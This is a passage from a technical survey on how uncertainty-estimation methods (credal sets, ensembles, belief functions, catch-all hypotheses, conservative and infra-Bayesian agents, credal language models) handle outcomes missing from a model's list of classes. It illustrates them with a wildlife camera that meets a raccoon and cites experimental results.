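Here $\ell$ is the loss from answering $\hat{y}$ when the truth is $y$, and both come from $\mathcal{Y}$, the list of outcomes. The ideal predictor $f^*$ chooses from the same three animals as the classifier, and the true distribution $P$ used to evaluate it covers only those three. If a network matched $f^*$ perfectly, its model uncertainty would be zero by this definition, but the raccoon would still be missing from the list. Their account of how more data reduces uncertainty also holds the inputs and outputs fixed, though they add that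 these can change in practice.

The theorem has the same limit. It concerns functions from a given set of inputs to a given set of outputs, and it does not require either set to be complete. If the gene is not among the inputs, a perfect network trained on the whole population assigns a 0.25 probability of illness to patients who are alike on the recorded inputs. It would assign the same probability in the clinic where nobody carries the gene and the true rate is 0.10. For the camera, a perfect network would return the exact frequencies of fox, badger and deer for every kind of photograph that can show one of them. Given a photograph of a raccoon, it would still divide all the probability among those three animals.

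## How credal methods respond to inputs from unlisted classes

A credal set over foxes, badgers and deer gives a raccoon an upper probability of zero, but it might still help if a program sends photographs that produce unusually wide sets to a ranger. This works only if the distributions in the set differ more for raccoons than for the listed animals, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that. Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression*, point out that the training loss calibrates a network's uncertainty only on inputs like the training data. Its uncertainty on other inputs is therefore arbitrary. They studied networks that predict numbers, but classifiers usually train on the same kind of loss.

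### When members disagree and when they agree

Suppose each member is a simple model that scores a photograph for "badger" by adding up weighted features. One feature is a ringed tail. None of the listed animals has one, so the feature's value is 0 in every training photograph. Its weight therefore does not affect any training prediction, so training does not change it, and each model keeps its random initial weight. For a raccoon, the feature's value is 1, and models that agreed on every training photograph now give different scores.

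Young calculates this disagreement for linear models that fit their training data exactly. Let $\sigma$ be the scale of the random starting weights, and let $Px$ be the part of a new input $x$ that the training inputs do not cover. The variance between the models' predictions is $\sigma^2 \lVert Px \rVert^2$, while a Bayesian whose prior has spread $\tau$ would have a variance of $\tau^2 \lVert Px \rVert^2$. Doubling $\sigma$ therefore quadruples the disagreement even if the data stay the same. But both variances contain the factor $\lVert Px \rVert^2$, which is larger for inputs with more unfamiliar content, so in this simple case disagreement can rank photographs correctly even though its size is meaningless.

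Common training practices can remove the disagreement entirely. Many procedures penalise large weights, which would shrink the unused ringed-tail weight towards zero in every model. The models would then agree about the raccoon without having learned anything about it. Young proves more generally that disagreement collapses when the training objective has a single best predictor, even if the true epistemic uncertainty is above zero.

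The networks can also agree because the unlisted animal has features they have learned to use. If they all recognise badgers by a dark-and-light face, they may all classify the raccoon as a badger, and the credal set will be narrow and wrong.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give a way to measure how much error such agreement hides. Let $\bar L$ be the members' average loss, $L_{\text{pool}}$ the loss of their combined prediction, and $E$ the loss that would remain even if one knew the true probabilities. Then

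$$\bar L - E = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{pool}})}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{pool}} - E)}_{\text{invisible}}.$$

The visible part is the error that pooling removes, which is zero if all members agree. Suppose a photograph clearly shows a badger, so that $E = 0$, but two networks mistake it for a fox and give badger probabilities of only 0.2 and 0.1. Their average loss is 1.96, and the loss of their average prediction is 1.90. The difference of 0.06, only 3% of the error, is the part visible as disagreement.

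Experiments suggest that disagreement between models says less about their error away from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) examined five networks that predict how a situation will develop after an action. The correlation between their disagreement and their error was 0.678 in situations typical of the task and 0.027 in situations that came from random actions.

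### Uncertainty about which label applies

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem lies in the whole approach rather than in particular methods. A classifier's uncertainty concerns which known label applies, whereas detecting a foreign input requires judging whether it comes from the same distribution as the training data. A classifier may therefore be uncertain about an ordinary photograph and confident about a foreign one.

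In one test, a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) correctly classified 95% of test images from those classes. It was then given images of dogs, and each image was scored by *Mahalanobis distance*, the distance between the network's internal features for an image and the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. To recognize cats, the network only had to tell them from vehicles, so its training had not rewarded features that distinguish cats from dogs.

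In another test, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the dogs from the real trucks.

The same problems appeared in larger networks trained on ImageNet:

- Some ordinary ImageNet photographs show several listed objects, which makes a single label uncertain. When the researchers compared these photographs with images from unlisted classes, confidence scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6.
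- Networks were as confident about images of striped textures as about ordinary photographs.
- Across 14 networks and three collections of foreign images, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted 66.5% of the foreign ones on average.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much a better score could help. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and foreign images, which a real detector could not do because it would not have the foreign images in advance. On the hardest collection, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points short of perfect, even with features from the largest network. They call this shortfall irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might reduce it.

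None of these tests used a credal set or an ensemble. The argument still applies to credal sets in principle, because the width of a set measures disagreement about which listed label applies. But several networks might have disagreed about the dogs where one network was confident. Tests on single networks can't show how often that would happen.

### More data about the familiar classes

Li and colleagues make a separate argument against using epistemic uncertainty to detect foreign inputs. As a learner is trained on more photographs of the listed animals, its posterior over the weights narrows, and in the limit epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though raccoons are as foreign as they were at the start. Li and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty, even if measured perfectly, is not a measure of foreignness.

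One experiment tested an approximately Bayesian method rather than a credal one. It used the fixed features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, with a single linear layer trained on top to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. A *Laplace approximation*, which represents the posterior by a normal distribution, supplied the uncertainty about that layer's weights. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and detection of inputs from unlisted classes worsened, approaching the performance of a single setting of the weights.

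The argument is strongest for models like this linear layer, in which enough data can determine every weight. In a whole network, many weight settings could agree on every possible photograph of a fox, badger or deer and still differ on raccoons, so even unlimited photographs of the listed animals might not determine how the network responds to a raccoon. Young's hidden bit is an extreme example, since it stays uncertain however much data the learner collects in the wrong place. Whether trained networks differ in this way in practice depends on the training procedure, as the ringed-tail example shows.

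Decalibration is the credal method closest to the case that Li and colleagues describe, because as the training set grows, its sets shrink for every photograph, including one of a raccoon.

One possible remedy is *outlier exposure*, which trains the network to give equal probabilities to all classes on a collection of foreign images. In Li and colleagues' tests, this improved detection for most collections of foreign classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of the familiar classes. It could also prevent detection based on the width of a credal set. If every network learned to give each of the three animals a probability of 1/3 for anything unfamiliar, the networks would agree and the set would have no width. The prediction would have high entropy, but the credal measures would count it all as aleatoric uncertainty.

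### Credal sets on ImageNet

Hofman and colleagues provide a more direct test, because their benchmark applies credal methods to images from outside ImageNet's list of 1,000 classes. The "near" images come from classes that resemble the listed ones. They include 5,879 photographs that researchers had inspected individually to make sure that they showed no listed object. The "far" images show textures and species from the nature-observation platform iNaturalist. Every method used a ResNet-50 and its own measure of epistemic uncertainty where it had one. The AUROC figures are averages over three runs:

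| Method | Near classes | Far classes |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Credal ensembling | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| Credal Bayesian deep learning | 0.800 | 0.823 |
| Decalibration | 0.644 | 0.678 |

The relative-likelihood method did best on near classes, but it still ranked a random ordinary image above a random foreign one about one time in five. It beat the deep ensemble by 2.3 points on near classes and 0.7 on far ones.

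Some of the credal methods' advantage probably comes from how they score disagreement. The credal wrapper, which changes only how an ordinary ensemble's outputs are interpreted, scored 1.7 points above the deep ensemble on near classes. *Temperature scaling*, which adjusts how confident a single network's probabilities are without changing its choice of label, also beat the ensemble on near classes, though it does not represent disagreement.

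The ranking also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, relative likelihood scored 0.917 on near classes and 0.951 on far ones, compared with 0.901 and 0.928 for the ensemble and 0.872 and 0.912 for the single network. Credal Bayesian deep learning, which had done well on ImageNet, scored only 0.872 and 0.898. Decalibration scored far below the single network on both datasets, so putting a credal set around a prediction does not by itself improve detection.

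Pretraining may have limited the ensembles in the ImageNet test. Hofman and colleagues started the ResNet-50 from weights already trained on ImageNet, then trained it further. If all members of an ensemble shared these starting weights, they probably disagreed less than separately trained networks would. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found such an effect in language models, where disagreement fell predictably as members shared more of their training before separating.

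### Shrinking disagreement in large networks

Larger networks raise a further difficulty, which Kirsch (2024) calls *epistemic uncertainty collapse* in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. Its simplest form comes from averaging. Suppose four networks give fox probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. A credal set built from them ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 for fox. Averaging the first two networks gives 0.7 and averaging the last two gives 0.5, so a set built from the two averages ranges only from 0.5 to 0.7, even though there is no new information about the photograph. As the groups grow, the disagreement between their averages disappears.

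Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. Predictions on images of house numbers differed less between larger groups, and AUROC fell modestly.

Kirsch suggests that wide networks do something similar internally by averaging over many diverse parts, so an ensemble of them would behave like an ensemble of ensembles. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, widening the networks reduced disagreement about both the digits and unfamiliar images of clothing. Even so, detection of the clothing improved slightly, and accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath, who first ran this experiment, found a significant deterioration with CIFAR-10 but not with the digits.

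Kirsch looked for hidden diversity in one wide network by extracting ten sub-networks from it, learning which weights to keep in each. The sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks. This fits the hypothesis of internal averaging, though Kirsch says it does not prove it. But the entropy of the sub-networks' combined prediction was worse at detecting clothing than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

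Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, attribute part of the collapse to mutual information, the usual measure of disagreement. If one network gives fox a probability of 1 and another gives fox 0.9 and badger 0.1, the average entropy, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty, is 0.163, while the mutual information, which counts as epistemic uncertainty, is only 0.036. For two networks and two classes, Christensen and colleagues prove that no other pair of predictions with the same total uncertainty has a larger epistemic share. Larger networks make more confident predictions, so more of their predictions fall in the region where this limit applies.

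For the same two predictions, the credal set gives fox a probability between 0.9 and 1, so its lowest entropy is 0 and its highest is 0.325. Using the difference to measure epistemic uncertainty counts all the uncertainty as epistemic. A credal measure can therefore avoid this limit, but if the networks' predictions converge, as in the averaging example, the set shrinks by any reasonable measure.

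Christensen and colleagues also tested detection of unlisted classes, using ordinary ensembles and dropout networks rather than credal sets. They trained networks with between 4 million and 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, leaving out three of the ten classes to serve as the unlisted ones. Epistemic uncertainty fell to about 20% of the total in the largest networks, yet detection of the omitted classes improved with network size. Adding members to the ensemble also improved detection and raised the epistemic share of the uncertainty.

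Detection can improve while disagreement shrinks because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, not on their size. But if an alarm triggers at a fixed score, a threshold chosen for a small network might never be reached with a larger one.

How quickly disagreement shrinks seems to vary between kinds of model. The rates that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate for language models imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by about 17% to 37% and the invisible error by about 32% to 53%. Disagreement would therefore reveal a larger share of the remaining error as models grow, though the exact share depends on an uncertain estimate of the unavoidable loss. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that disagreement collapses more severely in networks that process graphs, even at standard sizes. When the inputs shifted and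 errors grew, the ensemble members still largely agreed, and combining them improved the loss by less than 3%.

### Flagging an input, rejecting the list and forming a class

Even a reliable alarm would do only part of what a designer might want when a raccoon appears. The designer might want the system to flag the photograph as unusual, to reject the list by concluding that the animal is not a fox, a badger or a deer, and to form a new class that will also cover the next raccoon.

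A photograph of a listed animal can also be unusual. A fox half hidden by snow might produce exactly the same credal set as a raccoon, even though "fox" is one of the three labels and "raccoon" is not. A designer can add a rule that outputs "none of these" whenever the set exceeds a certain width, but that conclusion comes from the rule and is only as reliable as the assumption that wide sets usually indicate unlisted animals.

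This assumption is weak when unlisted animals are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 photographs show unlisted animals, a detector that performs like the average in Li and colleagues' test of 14 networks would flag about 34 of those 100 and 495 of the others, so only about one flag in sixteen would be correct. These figures come from single networks, and a better detector would improve the proportion. But a program that treated every flag as proof of an unlisted animal would usually be wrong unless false alarms were very rare.

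Forming a class also requires recognising which flagged photographs belong together. A raccoon and a coypu might produce equally wide credal sets, so the width would not show that they were different animals, or that two photographs of raccoons belonged to the same species. The network's internal features might help to group the photographs, but in Li and colleagues' test they would have grouped the dogs with the cats.

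A ranger who opens the flagged photograph may recognise the raccoon immediately, but the camera's outcome space stays the same until a designer adds a fourth label.

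## Methods that leave room for unlisted possibilities

A designer could also add a fourth label, "other", before any raccoon appears. The lower probability of "fox, badger or deer" could then fall below one, but the designer would still have to decide how much probability to give "other" and what evidence should change that amount. Other methods leave room for unlisted possibilities elsewhere, such as in the empty set or in a collection of models of the world.

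### Training an "other" class

A classifier learns a label from examples, so the designer needs images of "other" to train it on. To test how well such training generalises, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other", and then gave it images from CIFAR-100's remaining classes. The "other" class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

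The network had learned something like "cups, skyscrapers and similar things" instead of "neither a keyboard nor a porcupine". Li and colleagues conclude that an "anything else" class needs training examples that share some structure and represent the inputs the system will receive later. They consider this unrealistic in fields such as autonomous driving, where each surprise is different. If the camera's designers filled "other" with pictures of hikers and parked cars, the classifier might still label a raccoon as a badger. Training several networks on the same examples would not help much, because every member of the credal set would learn the same narrow meaning of "other".

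### A hypothesis without a likelihood

Philosophers of science discuss a similar device, the *catch-all* hypothesis, which says only that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Bayes' rule gives the odds of "other" after observing $x$ as

$$\frac{P(\text{other} \mid x)}{P(\text{listed} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{other})}{P(\text{listed})} \times \frac{p(x \mid \text{other})}{p(x \mid \text{listed})}.$$

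The numerator of the last fraction is hard to specify because "not on the list", unlike "fox", seems to imply nothing definite about what a photograph will look like.

An example adapted from Li and colleagues shows why the numerator matters. Suppose a measurement of an animal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for listed animals and 2 for unlisted ones. Measurements of 2 and −2 are equally unusual for a listed animal. But a measurement of 2 is about 7.4 times as probable for an unlisted animal as for a listed one, while a measurement of −2 is only about 1/400 as probable. Knowing how unusual a photograph is for foxes, badgers and deer therefore does not settle whether it shows something else.

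De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) defends catch-alls against the objection that nobody can sensibly assign them a probability. She argues that a person can have evidence about a catch-all without knowing its content. In her example, someone has received a wrapped book and can think only of novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something that is neither. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may also reasonably expect the current ones to fail.

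She also argues that catch-alls are not the only hypotheses that are hard to assess. Someone who knows no physics may not know how to compare two named theories, and a scientist may understand two theories but find that the evidence barely favours either. If hard-to-assess hypotheses were unacceptable, Bayesians would have to give up many ordinary ones as well.

Her examples are convincing about the overall probability of "other", but they help less with the camera, where we need a likelihood for each photograph. Knowing that unlisted animals are common in the region raises the probability of "other" for every photograph, but does not identify the one with the raccoon.

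A catch-all makes later discoveries easier to handle. When the designers learn about raccoons, they can split "other" into "raccoon" and "anything else", and the probabilities of fox, badger and deer can stay the same. This turns what the first section called expansion into refinement, which is how de Canson thinks Bayesians should model all growth in awareness.

### Reserving a share for anything else

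De Canson suggests in a footnote that an imprecise probability for the catch-all deserves attention. She finds it curious that several critics of catch-alls recommend imprecise probabilities for other cases of severe uncertainty.

Contamination is one way to construct such a probability. An earlier section described mixing a distribution with an arbitrary one over the same outcomes. Here each member of the credal set is mixed with an arbitrary distribution that also covers "other" and has a share $\varepsilon$ that the designer chooses. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the camera's set from the first section changes as follows:

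| | Original range | Range after contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.19 to 0.62 |
| Badger | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.285 to 0.715 |
| Deer | 0.10 | 0.095 to 0.145 |
| Other | Not listed | 0 to 0.05 |

The upper probability of "other" is now positive, and the lower probability of "fox, badger or deer" is 0.95. But both numbers are the same for every photograph, whether it shows a typical fox or a raccoon. A program that alerted a ranger whenever the lower probability of the three animals fell below a threshold would send either every photograph or none. The designer could let $\varepsilon$ depend on how unusual the photograph looks, but $\varepsilon$ would then be only as reliable as the detector of unusual photographs.

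Evidence changes the probability reserved for "other" only through the likelihood for unlisted animals, which is missing. Suppose the probability of "other" ranges from 0 to 0.05 before an animal is measured, and the measurement is 2. If the designer knew the distribution for unlisted animals, the upper probability of "other" would rise to about 0.28. If the designer allowed any likelihood, it could rise to almost 1. The lower probability stays at zero in both cases, because some members of the set give "other" no probability and Bayes' rule cannot change that. A set built this way can show that an unlisted animal is possible, but measurements alone never make it probable under every member.

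The designer can get a better estimate by having a ranger check some photographs. If 5 of 100 show unlisted animals, the imprecise Dirichlet model with $s = 2$ and the two categories "listed" and "unlisted" gives "unlisted" a probability between 5/102 and 7/102, or about 0.049 to 0.069. This range no longer includes zero, and further checks would narrow it. But the estimate is a rate for the whole collection, and it may be wrong if the camera moves somewhere else.

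### Belief assigned to the empty set

A *belief function* distributes a total mass of 1 among sets of outcomes, as in the earlier calculation of the generalised Hartley measure. The belief in a set is the total mass on the non-empty sets it contains. Usually the empty set has no mass, so belief in the whole list is 1.

*The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2013) allows mass on the empty set, which lowers the belief in the whole list of answers below 1. *About Updating* (Smets, 2013) explains when this makes sense. Under the *closed-world assumption*, the list is exhaustive, while under the *open-world assumption*, the true answer may lie outside it. Suppose the list is fox, badger and deer. In a closed world, "it is not a fox" means the same as "it is a badger or a deer". In an open world, the two statements differ because an animal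 that is not a fox could also be a raccoon.

Suppose the camera's evidence puts a mass of 0.5 on "fox", 0.3 on "fox or badger" and 0.2 on "fox, badger or deer". A footprint then rules out foxes and badgers. The 0.2 moves to deer, the only animal left in its set, but the other 0.8 supports only excluded animals. In a closed world, the analyst discards that 0.8 and rescales the rest, so belief in deer becomes 1. In an open world, the 0.8 goes to the empty set, and belief in "fox, badger or deer" falls to 0.2.

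This reserve comes from conflict in the evidence, so nobody has to choose its size in advance, and it can differ between photographs. But conflict can have other causes. If the ranger had misread a fox's footprint, the empty set would receive the same mass of 0.8. If the photograph and the footprint both looked like a badger's, there would be no conflict, even if the animal was unlisted.

Random-set neural networks, which predict belief functions over sets of classes, do not use the empty set to represent the possibility that none of the classes applies. For a photograph of a fox, the training target is a belief of 1 in every set that contains fox and 0 in every other set. The 2025 thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* leaves out the empty set because every training example belongs to a known class, so the network has no labels from which to learn when none of the classes applies. With many classes,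 the network also omits most other sets. For 100 classes, the thesis suggests keeping the individual classes plus perhaps 200 larger sets of classes that look alike.

A 2022 paper, also titled *Epistemic Deep Learning*, did include the empty set. Its network for predicting whether patients had diabetes had four outputs: the empty set, "no", "yes" and "either". The network was right for 72.9% of test cases, about the same as an ordinary network's 73.4%. But every patient in the data had one of the two labels, so the empty set was never the right answer.

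### An agent that avoids unprecedented events

The methods so far set aside probability for an unlisted label. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) examines how an agent can avoid disasters that its designers never thought to forbid. For example, the agent could be a program that manages the nature reserve by opening gates and filling feeders, with a ranger as its mentor.

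The agent has a large collection $\mathcal{M}$ of *world-models*. Each one predicts the observations and rewards that would follow from any sequence of actions. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probability of each world-model by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a level $\beta$ that the designer has chosen. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$.
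3. It finds the policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) with the best worst case over that set:
$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$
where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected reward of $\pi$ if world-model $\nu$ is true.
4. It follows that policy or lets the mentor act. It always defers if the worst case is zero for every policy, and it may defer if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

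The worst case would be the same if it were taken over all mixtures of the chosen models, so the agent acts as if it had a credal set of worlds.

The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has not yet happened, such as opening a particular gate during a flood. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\mu_E$ be a world-model that agrees with $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward for ever. If $\mu_E$ is in the set, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

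$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$. (Cohen and Hutter write the denominator as a product of two terms that equals this number.) If $w(\mu_E)$ is 0.0001, then $\beta = 0.999999$ guarantees a probability of at least 99%. At $\beta = 0.95$, the formula guarantees nothing.

Ordinary experience does not remove this reserve. Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ and $\mu$ make identical predictions, so the ratio of their probabilities does not change. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero.

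The agent is also cautious about harmless novelties, because the theorem does not distinguish a flood from a new and better feeder. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They also say their agent is computationally tractable only with very simple collections of models.

The theorem assumes that $\mathcal{M}$ contains both the true environment and $\mu_E$. Whether it contains $\mu_E$ depends on how hard the event is to compute. The designers may never have thought of the flood, but the agent gives positive probability to a world in which opening the gate is disastrous, and this affects its decision. By Steele and Stefánsson's definition, the agent is therefore aware of the possibility, so the "unknown unknowns" in the title are unknown to the designers but not to the agent.

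### Hypotheses that leave part of the world undescribed

*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment has positive prior probability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why this assumption is a problem for an agent that is part of the world it is trying to predict. A complete model of the world would have to include the agent itself, and the best-known theoretical agent that satisfies the assumption is much larger than any environment it can learn about.

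*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in a series of posts in 2020, weakens this assumption. Each of its hypotheses is a convex set of distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst member of the set. A hypothesis for the camera might contain every distribution in which at most one photograph in ten shows a deer on dry nights, with no restriction on wet nights. Suppose deer visits on wet nights followed a pattern too complicated for any model the agent could store. A Bayesian agent would then have no true hypothesis, but this one would still be true because it allows any pattern on wet nights.

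*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes one family of such hypotheses. In each situation, a hypothesis recommends one action and states a minimum for it. Let $r$ be the immediate reward and $f$ a number between 0 and 1 that the hypothesis attaches to the next state. The recommended action has the set

$$\{\mu : \mathbb{E}_\mu[f + r] \ge c\},$$

which contains every distribution $\mu$ over rewards and next states whose expected total is at least $c$. Every other action has the set of all distributions, so the hypothesis makes no prediction about it. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies a simpler problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose outcomes come from unknown convex sets. The work continues in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

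Cohen and Hutter use a set because the agent does not know which of its models is true, whereas Kosoy and Appel use sets because every complete model the agent can store may be false. The infra-Bayesian agent still needs at least one true hypothesis, but a less specific hypothesis is easier to satisfy. It also guarantees less. If a hypothesis allowed every distribution, it would always be true, but the agent would have no reason to prefer any action.

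The sets leave open how outcomes arise, but the outcomes still come from a fixed space. A space of raw images already includes a photograph of a raccoon, whereas a space containing only the labels fox, badger and deer has no label for it.

### Learners that add to their own list

Some learners begin with an incomplete list of possibilities and extend it. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Joseph Halpern, Nan Rong and Ashutosh Saxena, 2010) builds on the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. In this version, the agent knows only some of the actions. A special "explore" action sometimes reveals a new one, and the agent may also reach new states by trying actions it already knows.

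What the agent can achieve depends on how the chance of discovery changes as exploration keeps failing. Let $D(t)$ be the chance that attempt $t$ reveals the last undiscovered action after all earlier attempts have failed. Near-optimal play is learnable if these chances add up to infinity, but not if their sum is finite. Two cases show the difference:

- If $D(t) = 1/(t+1)$, the chance that the action is still hidden after $T$ attempts is $1/(T+1)$, which approaches zero.
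- If $D(t) = 1/(t+1)^2$, the chance that it stays hidden for ever is 1/2.

In the second case, an agent that has explored a million times without success cannot tell whether it has found everything. Even in the first case, the agent, unlike the camera, knows that actions may be missing, has a way to look for them, and knows $D$ in advance. It reserves time for exploring rather than a probability for any particular undiscovered action.

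Innes and Lascarides, in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), study agents that describe each state by several variables and may not know that some important variable exists. Such an agent learns by exploring and from an expert, whose advice can introduce a new variable. In their experiments, agents learned more effectively when they conserved the beliefs they had formed without the new variable. The result favours revising a model instead of starting again when a variable is added, though it depends on an expert who can supply the missing variables.

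Reverse Bayesianism conserves beliefs by requiring the odds between old events to stay fixed, but there are other ways to conserve them. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) describes an agent who suspects that her view of the world is missing something. She considers states that contain *shadow propositions*, which are placeholders for facts she cannot describe. When she becomes aware of a new proposition, she rules out the states that have no placeholder for it and replaces a placeholder with it in the others.

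For example, a ranger finds a damaged henhouse. She gives a probability of 0.8 to having thought of every local animal. If she has, her probability that a badger did it is 0.9, and if she hasn't, it is only 0.3. Overall, the badger's probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. When she first hears that raccoons exist in the area, she rules out the states in which her list was complete, and the probability drops to 0.3, even though she has learned nothing new about this henhouse. If she had been certain that her list was complete, the model would not constrain her new beliefs, much as Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe after an event with zero probability.

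### Language models

A language model builds its answers from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so it can spell "raccoon" even if nobody listed raccoons as a possible answer. Hofman and colleagues point out that most methods for measuring uncertainty assume the outcome is a number or comes from a finite list, so language models need separate treatment. Their software handles them with measures such as semantic entropy, which involves generating several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how spread out they are across the groups.

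*Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025) extends random-set networks to text. The model predicts a belief function over sets of possible next tokens. Its vocabulary is closed, like the list of classes in the earlier networks, but this matters less because tokens can be combined into answers that nobody listed. The belief function describes only the next token, so it does not directly measure the support for a complete answer.

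Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, build credal sets over complete answers. They train several *adapters*, small sets of extra weights, on top of one language model whose weights stay fixed. The adapters differ in their size, their learning rate, the parts of the model they modify and the random sample of training data they see. As in an ensemble, the adapters' differing predictions form the credal set. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that remain possible.

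For open-ended questions, the system cannot write out every possible answer, so it adds each adapter's *unexplored mass*, the probability of everything it has not written out, to the upper probabilities. Suppose two adapters give these probabilities after the system has written out two answers:

| | Badger | Fox | Unexplored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Adapter 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

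Badger has a lower probability of 0.5. Without the unexplored mass, fox has an upper probability of 0.3, and the system would answer "badger". Including the unexplored mass raises fox's upper probability to 0.5, the larger of 0.2 + 0.1 and 0.3 + 0.2. Badger's lower probability no longer exceeds fox's upper probability, so the system returns both answers. The size of the unexplored mass depends on the adapters' probabilities and on how many answers the system has written out, not on a designer's choice, and more searching reduces it.

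On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to one answer 73–91% of the time and was right in 89–98% of those cases. When the researchers corrupted the accompanying text, the commitment rate fell from 87–92% to 65–71%. A lower rate is desirable here, but the system still committed on about two-thirds of the questions with corrupted text. Some of those answers may have been justified, since the model might be able to answer without the text. On open-ended questions with accompanying text, the system was up to 19 percentage points more accurate than the comparison methods, which included semantic entropy, when each answered the same share of questions.

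The unexplored mass covers answers that the adapters already give some probability but the system has not written out. It reflects a limit on searching, which differs from unawareness. If zoologists named a new species last week, every adapter could spell the name but would probably give it almost no probability as an answer. The adapters' probabilities would also be close together, because they share an underlying model and its training text, so the credal set would give the species a narrow range near zero.

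Giving the species a very small probability is still better than leaving it out, as the camera does, because a small probability can rise. If a user put the species' name and description in the prompt, the model might answer with that species without retraining.
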